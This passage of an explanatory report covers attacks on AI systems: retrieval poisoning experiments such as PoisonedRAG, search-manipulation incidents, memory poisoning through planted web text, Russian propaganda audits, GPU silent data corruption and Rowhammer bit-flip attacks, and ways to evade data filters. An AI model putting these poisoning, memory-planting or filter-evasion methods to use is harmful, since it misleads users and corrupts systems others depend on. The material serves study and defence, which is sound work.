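| False content | A text that ranks high for one question | As long as the text stays up and ranks high | Deleting the text or blocking the site |
| Planted instructions | A text that the system reads | Usually one conversation, unless the system reads the text again | Deleting the text or blocking the site |
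| False memory | A text that the assistant reads once and takes a note from | Until someone deletes the note, even if the original text is gone | Deleting the note for every affected user |
| Poisoned training data | Enough text in the training set before training starts | Often the life of the model | Retraining or correcting the model |

False content is the easiest of these to produce, and filters for suspicious commands will not catch it because it contains none. An outdated page written in good faith misleads the model in the same way. If somebody finds and deletes a false page, the attacker can easily publish another.

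### Five texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known early experiment in *PoisonedRAG*. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from fetched texts. They used three public collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts and chose 100 factual questions for each. For every question, they picked a wrong answer and added five texts to support it. In their main setting, the attacker could not read the collection, test the retrieval software or query the model.

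Five planted texts make up about one in every 536,000 texts in the smallest collection. The attack made PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, give the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions in that collection, and to 99% and 91% in the two larger ones. For a planted text to work, the software must retrieve it and the model must draw the wrong answer from it. Comparisons with other kinds of text in the smallest collection show that both conditions matter.

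| Planted texts | Share of the five retrieved texts that were planted | Wrong answer given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the question but contain no answer | 100% | 3% |
| State the false answer but are not written to match the question | 48% | 69% |
| Instruct the model to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Match the question and state the false answer | 96% | 97% |

The last row also shows why the result is less general than it looks. The software fetched five texts and the attacker had planted five, so the model received little else. When Zou and colleagues had the software fetch more than five, the success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only if the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. Five false texts would therefore do less harm on a subject that many good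 sources cover than on one that nobody else has written about. The paper also proposes an attack meant for more realistic conditions, which can affect related questions as well.

The scoring also slightly overstated the attack's success, because it counted any answer that contained the false one as a success, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. When the researchers read GPT-4's answers themselves, they found a success rate of 92% instead of 97%.

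These models are now old, but the set-up is still a standard one. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) presents a newer attack, uses two of the same collections and compares the attack mainly with PoisonedRAG. It also adds the false passages directly to the collection. Such experiments therefore start after the attacker has gained access, as most laboratory work on training data does.

### Live search

Misleading information can be very easy to get into AI systems through the open web. In Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a journalist describes spending 20 minutes on a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page put the journalist first, citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite the post's title, this speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through search rather than training.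 It also helped that nobody else had written about the subject.

A false claim can mislead an AI system even when it is only part of an existing page. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports research in which 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia were often enough to make a system that retrieved them output spam.

In June 2026 a group of pranksters got DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes a short answer above the search results, to state that US president Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported the episode in August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) gives a fuller record, which dates the incident to 25 June and collects three earlier reports.

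Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that invents stories for AI systems to pick up, wrote that Vice President JD Vance caught rabies, bit Trump and died too. A site called WKNA 49 then presented the story as news. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist cited that article next to an unrelated ABC News report, which made the claim look better supported than it was. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool, and fixed the result.

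Accounts differ on the cause. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data" without specifying which. The citations and the repair both suggest input data. DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (2026), and DuckDuckGo could hardly have retrained those models to make the repair.

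Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire. One post gave Vance's age as 205. A human reader would get the joke, but the retrieval software matches text by subject, and the model either failed to detect the absurdities or did not act on them. Robbie Ford of Monash University said that companies use much the same methods to promote their brands in AI answers, so people may disagree about whether a given page is poisoning or marketing.

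### False entries in memory

A false page affects only the answers for which the system retrieves it. If the assistant saves a note from the page, the effect can spread to conversations that have nothing to do with it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a set of tests for this attack, describes memory as two operations, which in simplified form are:

memory after session *t* = update(memory after session *t* − 1, record of session *t*)

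notes read in session *t* = search(memory after session *t* − 1, request *t*)

The record of a session includes everything the assistant read, so a false statement on a web page can enter the assistant's memory when the session ends. The assistant may then retrieve it in any later session. In these tests, the attacker changes only what a tool returns in one session, not the user's requests, the memory software or any later result.

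*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes most earlier attacks on an assistant's memory for requiring direct access to the memory, or to the assistant itself, for which the attacker would need the user's credentials. *MemPoison*, an attack study from May 2026, objects that attacks designed for a memory that stores everything fail against the many assistants that save only the facts they select as worth keeping.

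Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested an attack that needs no special access. The attacker puts text in a document, web page or code repository to make an assistant that reads it save an invented fact about the user. Assistants using GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases, and those using Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, did so in up to 95%. These rates do not measure how often an assistant later retrieved the false memory and let it change an answer or action.

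Even if an assistant rarely acts on a false entry in its memory, the risk can add up because the entry stays there. If each later conversation has a hypothetical 2% chance of retrieving the entry and acting on it, the chance that at least one of the next 100 does so is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. The user may no longer remember the page the fact came from.

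A separate benchmark, also called *MemPoison* (2026), found in July that memory poisoning worked on several memory systems and model families. Checks made when a memory is saved stopped simple falsehoods much better than indirect ones, such as entries that have no effect until a certain context comes up. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found that defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning. One likely reason is that those defences look for instructions, while a false memory can be a plain statement about which bank the user prefers.

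There is less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* cites a February 2026 Microsoft security post on manipulating AI memory for profit, which suggests that marketing is among the first uses here too.

### The Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to influence chatbots' answers is by Pravda, the network of pro-Russian sites whose articles DFRLab counted in a web archive. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Writing for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network aims its articles at AI systems rather than human readers. As evidence of intent, they quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives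 "we can actually change worldwide AI".

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, according to *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025). The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of their answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

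*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in a Harvard journal on misinformation, reached a very different figure. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four copies of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

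The researchers attribute these few cases to data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Their counts by type of prompt support this. Five prompts closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and 20 of the 160 answers to them (12.5%) cited the network. Another five came from NewsGuard's report, and 14 of the 160 answers to those (8.8%) cited the network. The other three concerned well-known falsehoods that the mainstream press had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited it.

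This was a small study, as its researchers acknowledge. It collected 416 answers, but most of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer when a prompt was repeated, so the data is closer to 52 independent results, one for each combination of prompt and chatbot. It is also unclear how much Pravda contributed to the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, but nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot.

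Other groups have since run audits with different designs:

- For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages.
- The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, as InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports.
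- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard of six chatbots on 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately built its questions from data voids.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, present the largest audit, with 6,000 automatically generated questions, five models and nearly 90,000 answers.

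| Audit | What it counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Answers that repeated the false claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | Answers that confirmed the false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Answers that cited a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Answers that supported or amplified the claim | About 17% |
| NPR | Answers that failed to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |
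| GDI | Answers that repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Answers that agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### Why the rates differ so much

The questions explain much of the spread. If a share *v* of an audit's questions fall into data voids, then

overall rate = *v* × (rate for data voids) + (1 − *v*) × (rate for other questions)

Suppose a chatbot repeats falsehoods for 70% of questions in data voids and 2% of other questions. An audit with half its questions in data voids would find an overall rate of 36%. If only 1% of the questions were in data voids, the rate would be 2.7%. Both figures are correct, but an audit shows how often users meet a falsehood only if its mix of questions resembles what people really ask.

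The wording of the questions also affected how often Russian state-attributed sources appeared. Maristany de las Casas asked about each topic in three ways. Neutral questions produced such a source 11% of the time, questions that assumed a pro-Russian view 18%, and requests for material to support such a view 24%. The overall 18% is the average of the three. Only two links in the test led to Pravda sites.

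Audits also count different things. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the model named its source and warned that the claim was unconfirmed. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. That is about 20% and 34% of all their answers, far below the headline figure of 70%. A single answer is also weak evidence. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, the replies ranged from saying there was no evidence to an unqualified yes.

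The choice of questions does not fully explain the gap between 33% and 5%, because the academic researchers reused five of NewsGuard's prompts and wrote five others intended to be at least as obscure. They accuse NewsGuard of withholding the full list of prompts and of confusing answers that repeat a claim with answers that flag it. The second accusation is hard to reconcile with the breakdown in The Decoder, which lists debunked claims separately. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the academics did not, and companies had almost seven weeks between the two studies to correct the answers NewsGuard had publicised. Companies do make such corrections. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

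Data voids and deliberate manipulation also overlap more than the argument suggests. Some voids arise without any plan. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) notes that many good newspapers charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state media are free to read. But anyone can create a void by inventing an event, as the hot-dog championship shows, because no reliable source reports on things that have not happened. The academic study offers evidence against the idea that volume alone has tilted chatbots' answers on well-covered subjects, but its results also suggest that filling gaps with falsehoods sometimes works.

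### What would settle the dispute

The first thing missing is a sample of questions from real users. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That may be true, but only the companies have the records to show it. An independent team could draw a random sample from those records, with personal details removed, and count how many questions fall into data voids and how many answers mislead. Greene and Shapiro come closest so far, though a program wrote their questions. The program drew on ordinary news reports as well as propaganda, and answers to the news-based questions agreed even less with the Kremlin.

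Judging these systems fairly also requires comparing them with what people would otherwise use. In NPR's test, chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than a page of ordinary search results did, but AI summaries did so more often.

Showing that the Pravda network causes false answers would require an experiment. Researchers could ask the same model the same questions with search turned off, with normal search, and with search that excludes the network's sites. False answers given without search would have to come from training or guesswork. Any drop in false answers from normal search to the filtered search would measure how much the sites contribute through retrieval.

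GDI ran a small version of the last comparison on Claude. Blocking 191 sites reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. Yet about the same number of answers agreed with the claim, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Perhaps other sites had copied the claims, or the model tends to accept what a question implies. The sample is too small to tell. Researchers would need about 350 independent answers in each condition to detect a drop from 40% to 30% four times out of five.

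## Hardware that corrupts data and calculations

An AI system with sound training data, current records and trustworthy documents to search can still give a wrong answer because a chip changed a number. Silent data corruption is a hardware error that produces a wrong value without any error signal, so the program uses the value as if it were correct.

Most of the evidence comes from training large language models, which uses thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, for weeks or months.

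### Why a chip returns a wrong number

Some chips leave the factory with defects too slight for the manufacturer's tests to find. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, notes that heavy training work can activate such defects. Chips also wear out. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a healthy chip, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, without permanently damaging the hardware.

Ageing seems to cause more of these faults than one might expect. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the training clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Engineers found about 25% of the faults before the GPUs went into service, 25% in the first two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Each percentage represents only a handful of GPUs. After a GPU started making errors, its error rate usually rose. The vendor's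 analysis suggested that intensive computing gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

Radiation seems to matter less, at least at ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 incidents at the company, and engineers could reproduce each one on the GPU where it had occurred. Cosmic rays would not keep hitting the same chip, so the hardware itself was faulty.

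A faulty chip may still work correctly nearly all the time. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run gave a different result. Among the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from one in 100 million to 100%. Some errors appeared only in certain operations or with input numbers in a certain range. Another GPU passed every test after a restart, but the same fault came back a month later.

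### What one flipped bit does

The damage depends on which bit flips. Developers now usually train language models with numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent *E* and seven for the fraction *F*. Apart from a few special codes,

value = ± 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + *F*/128)

For 0.5, which is 2^−1, *E* is 126 (01111110 in binary) and *F* is 0. The exponent bits run from *j* = 0, the lowest, to *j* = 7, the highest. Flipping bit *j* from 0 to 1 adds 2^*j* to *E*, which multiplies the value by 2^(2^*j*). Flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor.

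| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit (1 to 0) | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Highest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.7 × 10^38 |

Most of these changes would hardly matter in a network with billions of weights, even the one that reduces a weight to almost nothing. But the highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes most weights, so flipping it makes the number enormous. For numbers from 1 up to 2, the flip produces the special code for infinity or "not a number". A random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting this bit.

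Real faults can be more complex than a single bit flip. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and found that some changed several bits at once. Lei and colleagues repeated one multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The right answer was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU sometimes returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Flipping the highest exponent bit would explain the near-zero results, because it would turn the right answer into about −2.5 × 10^−18.

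Faults can also corrupt the whole numbers that a program uses to keep count. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that made an error while sorting tokens between parts of a model. The program crashed a few steps later, and the error message pointed to a correct line of code. After a crash like this, engineers tend to suspect the software first and may spend days or weeks looking for a bug that does not exist.

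### How often it happens

The best-known figures on silent data corruption come from training runs of a few years ago. Ma, Pei and colleagues report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it in 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs. If all of them ran throughout, the 54 days took about 21 million GPU-hours, or 3.5 million per interruption.

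Lei and colleagues report newer and more detailed figures. They added a system that checked calculations during ByteDance's training jobs. It found the 18 incidents, on 13 GPUs, in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Google's estimate is similar, although the two companies use different chips and Google's cluster may have been a different size.

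Meta's figure leaves out any corruption that did not interrupt the job. At ByteDance, only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, and the others might have gone unnoticed without the new checks. The count of 18 is a minimum, because the engineers also replayed whole training jobs and investigated unexplained crashes, and found one more faulty GPU that the system had missed.

As the company removed bad chips, the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the deployment to five in the second. The average rate is a poor estimate of any one GPU's risk, because most GPUs will never cause an incident and a few defective ones may each cause several.

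### What the errors do to a model in training

To measure the harm, Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn after they failed its tests. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. They set up the software so that any two healthy machines would produce exactly the same numbers, which meant that any difference came from the faulty hardware.

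The researchers first looked at single training steps. After each step, they copied the correct weights onto the faulty machine so that errors could not build up. Each step computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the model's error would respond to a change in each weight. For each machine, they recorded the largest error in the gradient as a percentage of the size of the correct gradient. The highest of these figures was 5.1%, and most were below 2%.

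When Ma and colleagues stopped copying the weights, the models on the faulty machines gradually drifted away from the matching models on healthy machines. The training error, or loss, stayed almost identical between the two, so an engineer watching only the loss would have seen nothing unusual. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its model drifted quickly. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a small error is enough to push training onto a different path, and that the two paths then separate largely by themselves.

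A model whose weights were changed by faulty hardware does not necessarily perform worse. The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, most of the models trained on faulty machines disagreed with the model from a healthy machine on up to 6.2% of the answers. Shuffling the training examples differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers.

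In one severe exception, the loss suddenly jumped on three machines while the model was training on that set. Two of the models recovered because the jump came in the middle of training. On the third machine, it came near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy model scored 90.8%.

These experiments could overstate or understate the risk in a large training run. Each model trained entirely on one faulty machine, whereas a large run averages the gradients from many. If one machine in 1,000 has a 5% error in its gradient, the error in the average is about 0.005%. But averaging doesn't protect against a flip in the highest exponent bit, which can produce a value around 10^38, and dividing that by 1,000 still leaves 10^35. The models were also fairly small and the runs short, and taking the closest measurements slowed the chips down, which made errors rarer.

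Larger runs do show sudden jumps in loss. Zheng and colleagues describe ten attempts to resume training a model from the same saved copy. The loss jumped in six of them, each time at a different step, and engineers traced this to a defective GPU. A software bug would normally have appeared at the same step. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* also reports tests on real faulty hardware, in which the harm depended strongly on how stable the training was.

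### Errors that look small but last

Researchers cannot choose where real faults occur, so they also inject artificial ones. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) did this at the level of individual GPU instructions and found that some faults act like harmless noise while others make training stall or diverge. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared different parts of a language model by corrupting 100,000 numbers at a time, flipping four random bits in each, during 1% of the training steps. For each part, they recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end.

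Faults in most parts of the model caused a large jump that later training mostly repaired, while faults in the attention queries and keys caused only a small jump but left the largest lasting damage.

Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each token draws on other tokens. The model computes a query and a key for every token and multiplies one token's query by the keys of the others to get scores. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 and uses them to mix another set of numbers, called values. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fault raises the last score to 1,000, the shares become 0%, 0% and 100%.

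No share can exceed 100%, so the conversion hides the size of the error. A monitor that checks for abnormally large numbers later in the calculation will probably miss it, but the token still draws on the wrong words, and training adjusts the weights to fit. By contrast, a fault in the values can pass an enormous number directly to the next part of the model, where it is easy to detect.

When Xia and colleagues corrupted gradients instead, the location of the fault mattered much less, and the effect depended on the size of the gradients. Most gradients are tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0 and a bit flip tends to make them larger. The proposed remedy is to multiply all the gradients by 2^15 during the calculation and divide them by the same amount before updating the weights.

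For example, a gradient of 2^−20 has an exponent code of 107, or 01101011 in binary. Bit 4 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the gradient by 65,536. Scaling raises the code to 122, or 01111010, where bit 4 is 1, so the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536 and does little damage. Scaling does not help with the highest exponent bit, which stays 0 unless the scaled number reaches 2.

### Finding faulty chips and catching their errors

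Testing every GPU before use can miss many defective ones. Zheng and colleagues found that the usual artificial tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective devices. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's own diagnostic program on eight machines known to be faulty, and it caught two. They cite an earlier detection rate of about 70%, and attribute the difference to the strict tests these eight had passed before entering service, which had already screened out machines with obvious faults.

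Zheng and colleagues found no difference in temperature, clock speed or the usual error counters between healthy and defective GPUs, so checking the GPUs' results was the only way to detect the faults.

Checking every result by repeating it would roughly double the cost of training. A checksum is cheaper. Suppose a GPU has to multiply two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row total |
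| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *A*, row 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| *A*, row 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| *B*, row 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| *B*, row 2 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| *A* × *B*, row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| *A* × *B*, row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |

A program can also calculate the row totals of the answer directly from *A* and the row totals of *B*: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty GPU returns 23 instead of 22, the first row adds up to 42 instead of 41. For two tables with *n* rows and columns, the multiplication takes about *n*³ steps and the check only about *n*², so the check adds little computation to a large multiplication.

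Bfloat16 keeps so few digits that ordinary rounding also makes the totals differ. Ma and colleagues found in tests that checksums could not detect corruption reliably. Lei and colleagues got better results by calculating the totals from the more precise numbers that GPUs use internally before rounding. With bfloat16 totals, an error had to be roughly 10,000 times as large for the check to detect it as reliably.

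Training programs often calculate the same thing twice to save memory, so their system also compares short codes computed from the two results. Any difference indicates an error. When a checksum looks suspicious, the system repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle. The system slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it checked only a sample of the multiplications. It detected all eight faulty machines, of which the vendor's program had caught only two, although no single method worked on all eight.

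Xia and colleagues calculate the queries and keys twice, watch for abnormal changes in size elsewhere, and scale the gradients. These measures added 1.65% to the running time of a model with about a billion parameters and 6.76% for one with 0.6 billion. Under heavy artificial faults, unprotected training failed completely, while protected training ended close to the fault-free result.

That test used one-off errors and injected no faults when the program repeated a step. But GPUs at ByteDance had permanent defects, and a check that compares two calculations on the same chip would miss a defect that causes the same error both times. The check would probably still catch many of these defects, since most cause errors only intermittently. When only ten numbers were corrupt, the monitor for abnormal sizes detected 35% of the faults in the larger model and 15% in the smaller one, and gradient scaling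 provided most of the protection.

Once engineers suspect a fault, they have to find the GPU responsible. Zheng and colleagues split the cluster into two groups that repeat the same training steps on the same data, and look for where the results first differ. They then replay that part in more detail to identify the faulty GPU. ByteDance has used the method in 40 incidents, and training can usually resume within an hour of isolating the faulty group. The method works only if the software makes every healthy GPU produce identical results, because otherwise ordinary variation would hide the fault.

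### Error-correcting memory

Computer memory has had its own protection for decades. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each group of data bits. In a common design, any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits. The protection therefore depends on how many bits flip within one group:

- After one flip, the stored pattern is one bit away from the right pattern and at least three away from any other, so the memory restores the right one.
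- After two flips, the pattern may be equally close to two valid ones. The memory reports an error that it cannot fix.
- After three flips, the pattern may be only one bit away from a wrong one. The memory then "corrects" the data to that wrong value and reports nothing amiss.

Random bit flips are so rare that three seldom occur in the same group, so the design protects well against accidental memory errors. It can't detect or correct a wrong calculation, because the memory stores whatever result it receives.

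The two ByteDance studies differ on whether error correction is completely reliable against accidental corruption. Zheng and colleagues state that it protects the company's GPU memory and that memory was not the source of the corruption. Lei and colleagues found one case in which memory apparently was the source. A single bit of a number changed between the program saving the number and reading it back, and the error correction did not react. This happened in high-bandwidth memory, the type that data-centre GPUs use, and Lei and colleagues suggest that the error correction itself may have failed.

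### Flipping bits on purpose

Memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. When a program reads one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from neighboring rows until some of their bits flip. Attackers can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data that their program has no permission to access. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory since 2014.

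Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed in *GPUHammer* that Rowhammer also works on a GPU. They produced eight bit flips in the parts of memory they tested on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card. They then placed a weight from an image-recognition model where one of these flips occurred.

The model stored its weights in a different 16-bit format, which has only five exponent bits. Flipping the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2^16, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. This one change cut the model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, the level expected from random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell below 1% in all five models the researchers attacked.

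In this experiment, the attacker and the victim shared a GPU, and their programs took turns running on it. The researchers saw no bit flips on an RTX 3080, which has the same type of memory (GDDR6, according to their page), or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory. They tested few cards because GPU memory is soldered in place, so testing a new chip means buying a whole card.

Nvidia recommended switching on error correction, which is optional on the A6000. It can slow a model by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory. Error correction would have fixed all the flips in *GPUHammer*, because they were all single-bit flips.

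Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes several stronger attacks from April 2026, including one that produced 1,171 bit flips on a consumer card. The attacks were designed to corrupt the tables that record which program may use which part of the memory. An attacker who controls those tables can read and change everything in the GPU's memory, and one of the attacks also took full control of the host computer.

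In August 2026, Lin, Qu and two colleagues published GPUThor, the first Rowhammer attack to defeat error correction on Nvidia GPUs. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that it produced at least 500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. At that rate, several flips often land in the same group of bits. With error correction switched on, the researchers recorded 387 double errors, which the memory detected but could not fix, and two triple errors, which it silently changed to a wrong value.

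A double error can crash the GPU. On an A6000, the attack forced a reset about every two hours, and within a day the card reported that it was defective. The researchers also took control of the host computer while error correction was on. The Next Web reports that this worked on four workstation models, while The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) mentions a takeover only on the A6000.

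The silent errors are the most worrying for an AI system because they could change a weight without being detected. But only two occurred, compared with hundreds of detected errors. An attacker who tried to change a particular weight this way would probably crash the GPU many times first. Taking over the computer is more practical, because the attacker can then change any weight directly.

Nvidia now advises customers not to rely on error correction alone, according to a summary of its guidance by OSG (2026), which helps American research institutions share computers. It also advises administrators to restrict which parts of the main memory a GPU can reach, watch for error reports and unexpected resets, and review who shares each card. Nvidia says the memory restriction can block or greatly limit the takeover, although one of the April attacks worked despite a restriction of this kind. The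 researchers say a complete fix requires new hardware.

The researchers demonstrated GPUThor on four workstation cards, all with GDDR6 memory. Neither they nor Nvidia saw any bit flips in high-bandwidth memory. According to The Next Web, BleepingComputer reported that the paper describes a takeover as possible on the A100 too, because it uses the same class of error correction. An attacker would still have to cause bit flips in the A100's memory, which nobody has reported doing.

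### Accident or attack

For a company that trains large models, accidents are the more pressing problem, since they happen about once a week on a big cluster. A deployed decision system usually runs on far fewer chips. At ByteDance's rate, a benefits office with eight GPUs in constant use would have one incident about every 28 years. This estimate is rough, because the rate comes from training, which works the chips very hard, and because a defective GPU that passed the tests could cause repeated errors.

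Suppose the simple fraud classifier from earlier sections has a weight of 0.5 for a new bank account, and the facts about an honest claimant with a new account add up to −4, which gives a fraud probability of 1.8%. If a memory error flips the highest exponent bit of that weight, the model rates everyone with a new account, including this claimant, as certain frauds. Claimants with older accounts get the same scores as before, because their *x* for a new account is 0. The office would probably notice so many referrals, and reloading the model from a good copy would repair the weight.

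A fault in the calculations is harder to notice. It might change one score in 100,000 to another believable score, with no visible pattern. Some defects depend on the numbers involved, so a claimant could get the same wrong score whenever that chip processed the claim, and rerunning the calculation on the same machine might seem to confirm it.

An attacker could do more harm than a random fault by choosing which weight to change. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which bit flips gave a model a backdoor. But a Rowhammer attacker first has to run a program on the same vulnerable card, and so far only researchers have demonstrated the attack. In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls this kind of attack "largely theoretical". Anyone who already has wide access to a company's computers can more easily change the stored model file, as in the model-poisoning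 attacks described earlier.

| Where the decision system runs | Risk of accidental corruption | Risk of a Rowhammer attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The organisation's own GPUs, running only trusted programs | Low | Very low, because an attacker must break in first |
| Rented data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory | Low for each GPU | Very low on present evidence |
| A GDDR6 workstation card shared with strangers | Low | Serious, even with error correction |
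| Thousands of GPUs | An incident every week or so | Depends on the cards and who shares them |

Accidents are therefore a larger hardware risk than attacks for most decision systems, but the reverse is true for a system that shares a GDDR6 card with people its owner does not trust. The Next Web points out that a card can be exposed even without other users, because a downloaded model or software package may contain the attacker's program. Small organisations are perhaps the most likely to use workstation cards and the least likely to have someone checking what runs on them.

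The two risks call for partly different precautions. Giving each customer a separate card stops one customer from attacking another but doesn't protect against a worn-out chip. An office can catch a damaged weight by regularly running cases with known answers and comparing the model in memory with a stored copy. It can catch an occasional wrong calculation by scoring each claim on two different machines and sending any disagreement to a person. That would double the computing bill, which may be expensive for a language model but would be trivial for a small fraud classifier.

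## Detecting poisoned data and limiting its effect

Comparing a model in memory with its stored copy reveals weights that changed after training, but it doesn't reveal poisoning, because the stored copy contains the same poisoned weights. Li and colleagues group defences against poisoning by when they act. Before training, a developer can remove suspicious examples. During training, the developer can limit how much a few examples change the model. After training, anyone who holds the weights can search for a backdoor or try to remove it with further training. An organisation that downloads a finished model usually cannot see the training data, so it can only use the defences that work after training.

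### Filtering out unusual examples

In the earlier threshold classifier, rejecting values above 20 stopped one false record from moving the threshold far. Filters for real data apply the same idea to many numbers at once. A common filter computes the average of each class and discards perhaps the 5% of examples farthest from it.

Distance from the average is a weak test for poisoned data when each example has many features. Suppose an email filter uses 10,000 word counts, and each typically differs from its average by 1. These small differences add up, so an ordinary email lies about √10,000 = 100 units from the average. An attacker can write an email that matches the average on 9,999 words and differs by 100 on the remaining one. This email passes the distance check, even though its count for that word is 100 times further from the average than usual.

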